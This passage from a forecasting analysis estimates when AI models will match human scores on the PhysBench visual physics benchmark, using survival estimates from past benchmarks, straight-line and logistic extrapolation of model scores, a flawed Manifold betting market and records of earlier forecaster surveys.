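chance of a crossing by month t = 1 − (share uncrossed in month t ÷ share uncrossed in month 23)

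- **End of 2027:** 1 − 62.5 ÷ 75 = 17%
- **End of 2028:** 1 − 31.3 ÷ 75 = 58%

Changing the cut-off month moves the median date only from April to June 2028, because no benchmark reached human level between months 10 and 27.

The end of 2030 is month 71, but the record stops in month 69, so the estimate for that date is only a minimum of 58%, the same as for 2028.

| Cases used | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
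|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, as seen in January 2025 | 38% | 69% | At least 69% |
| All eight, no crossing by December 2026 | 17% | 58% | At least 58% |
| The same, general-purpose models only | 17% | 38% | At least 38% |
| Visual tests only | 7% | 14% | 26% |

The jump from 17% to 58% within a year is less informative than it looks because it comes from two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, which reached human level after 39 and 41 months. If we count only general-purpose models, the date HellaSwag reached human level is uncertain, and the figure for 2028 falls to 38%. The conditioned forecast also relies on only three benchmarks, which all reached human level between 2018 and 2023. It excludes GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, where reasoning models reached human level quickly, because PhysBench has already taken longer than they did.

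The visual row needs another method because no model is recorded as reaching human level on VCR or BLINK, so the survival estimate would give a zero chance for every date. The two tests have 79 months of observation in total. A common way to estimate a rate from zero events is to count half an event, which gives 0.5 ÷ 79, or 0.6% a month. At that rate, the chances over the 12, 24 and 48 months after December 2026 are the 7%, 14% and 26% in the table.

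Two tests are too small a sample to rule out much. If the true rate of reaching human level were 3.8% a month, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no test reach it in a combined 79 months. At that rate, the chances would be 37%, 60% and 84%, higher than the chances based on all eight benchmarks.

### Extrapolating PhysBench's own scores

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 49.49%. GPT-5 scored 64.4%, and Epoch AI's table of models dates the GPT-5 family to 7 August 2025. The best score rose by 14.9 points in just under 15 months, or about one point a month.

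A straight line through the two scores reaches 95% in February 2028 and the human score of 95.87% in March 2028. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out below 100%, reaches 95% in May 2030 and the human score in September 2030.

The curve follows the odds of a right answer instead of the score:

odds = share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers

GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly were 0.98, GPT-5's were 1.81 and the human participants' were 23.2. On the curve, the odds double every 17 months, so the 3.7 doublings needed to go from GPT-5's odds to the human participants' would take 62 months.

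If scores follow the line, each point takes a month, whether the score is 50% or 90%. GPT-5's error of 35.6% would halve in 18 months, halve again in nine and halve a third time in about four. The line would pass 100% in July 2028, so it must fail at some point. The two methods' estimates differ by two and a half years because nearly all the distance left is in the upper part of the scale, where each point removes a much larger share of the remaining errors.

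Other choices of scores give other dates for the human level.

| Scores used | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | March 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 | March 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5, with the curve starting at 25% | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| GPT-4o and o1 only | January 2029 | April 2032 |

The series with all three models is the best available. Adding o1 changes almost nothing, because its 55.11% lies close to both the line and the curve. *PhysNote* (2026), which gives a model written notes on physics to consult and revise, does not extend the series because its system scored below GPT-5. Starting the curve at 25%, the score expected from guessing, instead of zero makes the estimated date a year earlier.

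The last row uses only scores the PhysBench team measured itself and gives much later dates, so the faster pace depends on the single GPT-5 score in *OmniFysics*. If GPT-5's true score were 68%, the line would reach human level nine months earlier and the curve 16 months earlier.

Testing a newer model would improve the estimate more than refining the formula would. The line predicts a score of about 77% for a leading model released in September 2026, and the curve predicts about 76%. A result near 65% or 90% would show that both are wrong. The two predictions differ clearly only for models released about a year later, when the line gives 88% and the curve 83%.

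These dates are for a model's release, but PhysBench counts as reaching human level only once a score is published. GPT-5's score was published six months after its release. With the same delay, the estimate is September 2028 from the line and early 2031 from the curve.

### The same methods on earlier benchmarks

Extrapolating from two early scores would have worked badly on most of the earlier benchmarks. The next table shows the dates given by the line and the curve when each is drawn through two best scores from a benchmark, alongside what happened.

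| Benchmark | Scores used | Line | Curve | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 51.0% in June 2016, 70.3% in October 2016 | February 2017 | May 2017 | September 2018 |
| HellaSwag | 47.3% in May 2019, 85.2% in July 2019 | August 2019 | September 2019 | October 2022 |
| MMLU | 48.9% in September 2020, 60.0% in December 2021 | April 2025 | November 2026 | December 2023 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% in November 2023, 50.4% in March 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
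| BLINK | 51.26% in April 2024, 87.4% in January 2026 | June 2026 | February 2027 | None by September 2026 |

Both methods gave dates far too early for SQuAD and HellaSwag, where a better model soon gained the easy points, and far too late for MMLU, where early scores rose slowly. The forecast was right only for GPQA Diamond, where it reached just seven months ahead.

MMLU's scores look most like PhysBench's. They began near 49% and rose by 11 points in 15 months, then by another 26 points in the next 15 months, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%. If PhysBench's scores accelerated similarly, they would reach human level before 2030, the date the curve gives. But BLINK is closer to PhysBench in content, and the date the line gives for BLINK has already passed with no recorded score at human level.

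MMLU also gives a rough middle estimate. Gopher reached 67% of the estimated expert score in December 2021, and models passed that score 24 months later. GPT-5's score on PhysBench is the same share of human performance, but the error there has to halve 3.1 times, compared with only twice on MMLU. That would take 38 months at MMLU's pace. GPT-5's score was published in February 2026, so models would reach human level on PhysBench in April 2029.

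### Why the betting market gives no usable date

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, has a market about PhysBench itself, *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*. Its prices in March 2026 were as follows.

| Years | Price |
|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 30% |
| 2027–2028 | 44% |
| 2029–2030 | 27% |
| 2031–2032 | 26% |
| 2033–2034 | 26% |
| 2035–2036 | 26% |
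| 2037–2038 | 26% |
| 2039–2040 | 27% |

The chances add up to 232%, but they should add up to at most 100%, because a model can reach 95% for the first time in only one of these periods. The first two periods total 74%, which would leave at most 26% for everything after 2028, yet the prices for the other six total 158%.

The eight prices don't have to add up to 100% because people trade each answer separately. Manifold also lets a creator link the answers, so that buying one lowers the prices of the others. The creator of the PhysBench market chose separate trading, apparently by accident, and later confirmed in the comments that only one period can win.

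One trader asked whether a model that reached 95% in 2029 would make all the later periods win too. The prices don't make sense under that reading either. If each price were the chance that a model reaches 95% by the end of that period, the prices would have to rise from one period to the next, but they fall after 2028.

In a busy market, traders would have corrected the total by betting against all eight periods. Those bets would cost 5.68 units and return at least 7 once a model reaches 95%, a profit of at least 23% before the bets moved the prices. But the payout might be many years away, and this market seems to have had only 13 traders.

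Scaling the prices down to total 100% would give a 44% chance by the end of 2030 and a median in 2031 or 2032. Those figures look reasonable but mean little, because more than half of the forecast would come from the periods after 2028, whose nearly identical prices suggest that hardly anyone had traded them.

The prices in a linked market do form a distribution. In Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025), which asks the same question about GPQA, the probabilities for the five years listed add up to 99%, with 67% on 2026. Traders were probably right about the year, since a model from February 2026 scored 95.45% on the Diamond questions. But they had already cut 2025 to 0.9%, so they were forecasting only months ahead.

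### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both MMLU and MATH, organised a tournament in which forecasters predicted the best scores on the two tests for the coming years. Their predictions for June 2022 were much too low. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, but Chinchilla had already reached 67.6% that March. On MATH they expected 12.7%, but a Google model reached 50.3%.

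Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
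| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Unlike the general public, most of the forecasters worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

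The reasons people gave for their worst forecasts are relevant to PhysBench. On Cybench, some treated the test as hard and did not extend the existing trend. They also expected developers to hold back high scores that might draw scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecast a score close to the maximum because they thought scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The score stopped at 80.9%, although models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. People could easily make both mistakes with PhysBench, because its questions about light look out of reach today and its overall score has just begun to climb.

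All of these forecasts were for one year ahead. A forecast for PhysBench has to cover two to four years, which is closer to the range of the 2021 tournament. The longer range is a reason to allow for faster progress than the trend.

OSWorld also adds a case to the record, since models went from below the half-way band to just above its human baseline of 72.36% within about a year. The forecast from all cases stays the same, because PhysBench has already gone longer than that without a crossing. But the forecast from visual tests changes if reading a computer screen counts as a visual task. Those tests then have one crossing in about 91 months of observation, which implies a 12% chance that PhysBench reaches human level by the end of 2027, 23% by the end of 2028 and 41% by the end of 2030.

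### From the estimates to a forecast

There is perhaps a 15% chance that a model able to match people on PhysBench will exist by the end of 2027, rising to 40% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2030. The figures for 2027 and 2028 lie between the estimates based on all cases and those based on visual tests. The figure for 2030 is well above the visual estimate because the line, the curve and the comparison with MMLU all give release dates before the end of that year. Somebody must also test the model and publish the score. If the chance of that is 70% to 80%, the chances of a published human-level score by those dates are the 10%, 30% and 55% given at the start of this section.

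Three things could move the forecast a long way: faults in the answer key, training on similar questions, and a lack of tests.

#### If label noise limits the score

Chow and colleagues' check of mistakes suggests that about 0.5% of the questions are faulty. If a perfect solver is marked wrong on all of them, the curve levels off at 99.5% instead of 100% and reaches human level two months later. A larger share of faulty questions would cause a much longer delay.

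| Highest possible score | Curve reaches 95.87% |
|---|---|
| 100% | Autumn 2030 |
| 99.5% | December 2030 |
| 97% | November 2032 |
| 94% | Never |

If errors in the answer key limited scores to 94%, the curve would still reach the near-human threshold of 91.08%, but in mid-2030 instead of early 2029. To score above 94%, a model would have to learn those errors. A limit that low is unlikely, because people averaged 95.87% with the same key.

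#### If a developer trains on similar questions

General training in physics has raised PhysBench scores only slightly. The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* describes an experiment that added two kinds of training data, one on the properties of objects in pictures and one on events in videos. Together they raised QuantiPhy by 8.5 points and PhysUniBench by 7.5, but PhysBench by only 0.7, from 45.98% to 46.72%.

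Reinforcement learning had a larger effect, in both directions. When the developers rewarded only correct final answers, across mathematics, images and video, the PhysBench score fell by almost 10 points. It recovered by 13 points when they also rewarded the model for identifying materials and physical properties along the way. The finished model scored 50.07%, only two points more than Qwen3.5-4B, the model they started from. Hu and colleagues' simulator raised the overall score by even less.

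Training on questions that closely match a test, however, can greatly reduce a model's errors. The training described in *PhysBrain 1.5*, which included MindCube's own training questions, cut the error rate on MindCube by 79%. The same proportional cut would take GPT-5 from 64.4% to 92.6% on PhysBench, above the near-human threshold but still below human performance. A developer could use the PhysBench team's own training questions for this.

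If a leading developer did this in 2027 and published the result, the score would count under the rule for crossings, and the chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 would rise from 30% to perhaps 60%.

#### If nobody runs the test

Researchers may stop testing leading models on PhysBench before one reaches human level, and there are already signs of this. In September 2026, *PhysBrain 1.5* tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 28 benchmarks, but not on PhysBench. The OmniFysics-Nano-V2 developers did use PhysBench that month, but compared their model only with others of up to 7 billion parameters. In April, *PhysNote* still used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as examples of closed commercial models.

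Newer, harder tests such as *TriPhysBench* also compete with PhysBench for attention, because they may soon be better at distinguishing future models.

If no one tests leading models on PhysBench again, the chance of a recorded crossing falls to almost zero, but the chance that some model could match people by the end of 2030 stays at about 70%. PhysBench would then be a censored case, like DROP and VCR. If developers instead published a PhysBench score with every new model, as they once did for MMLU, the chance of a recorded crossing by the end of 2030 would rise from 55% to nearly 70%.
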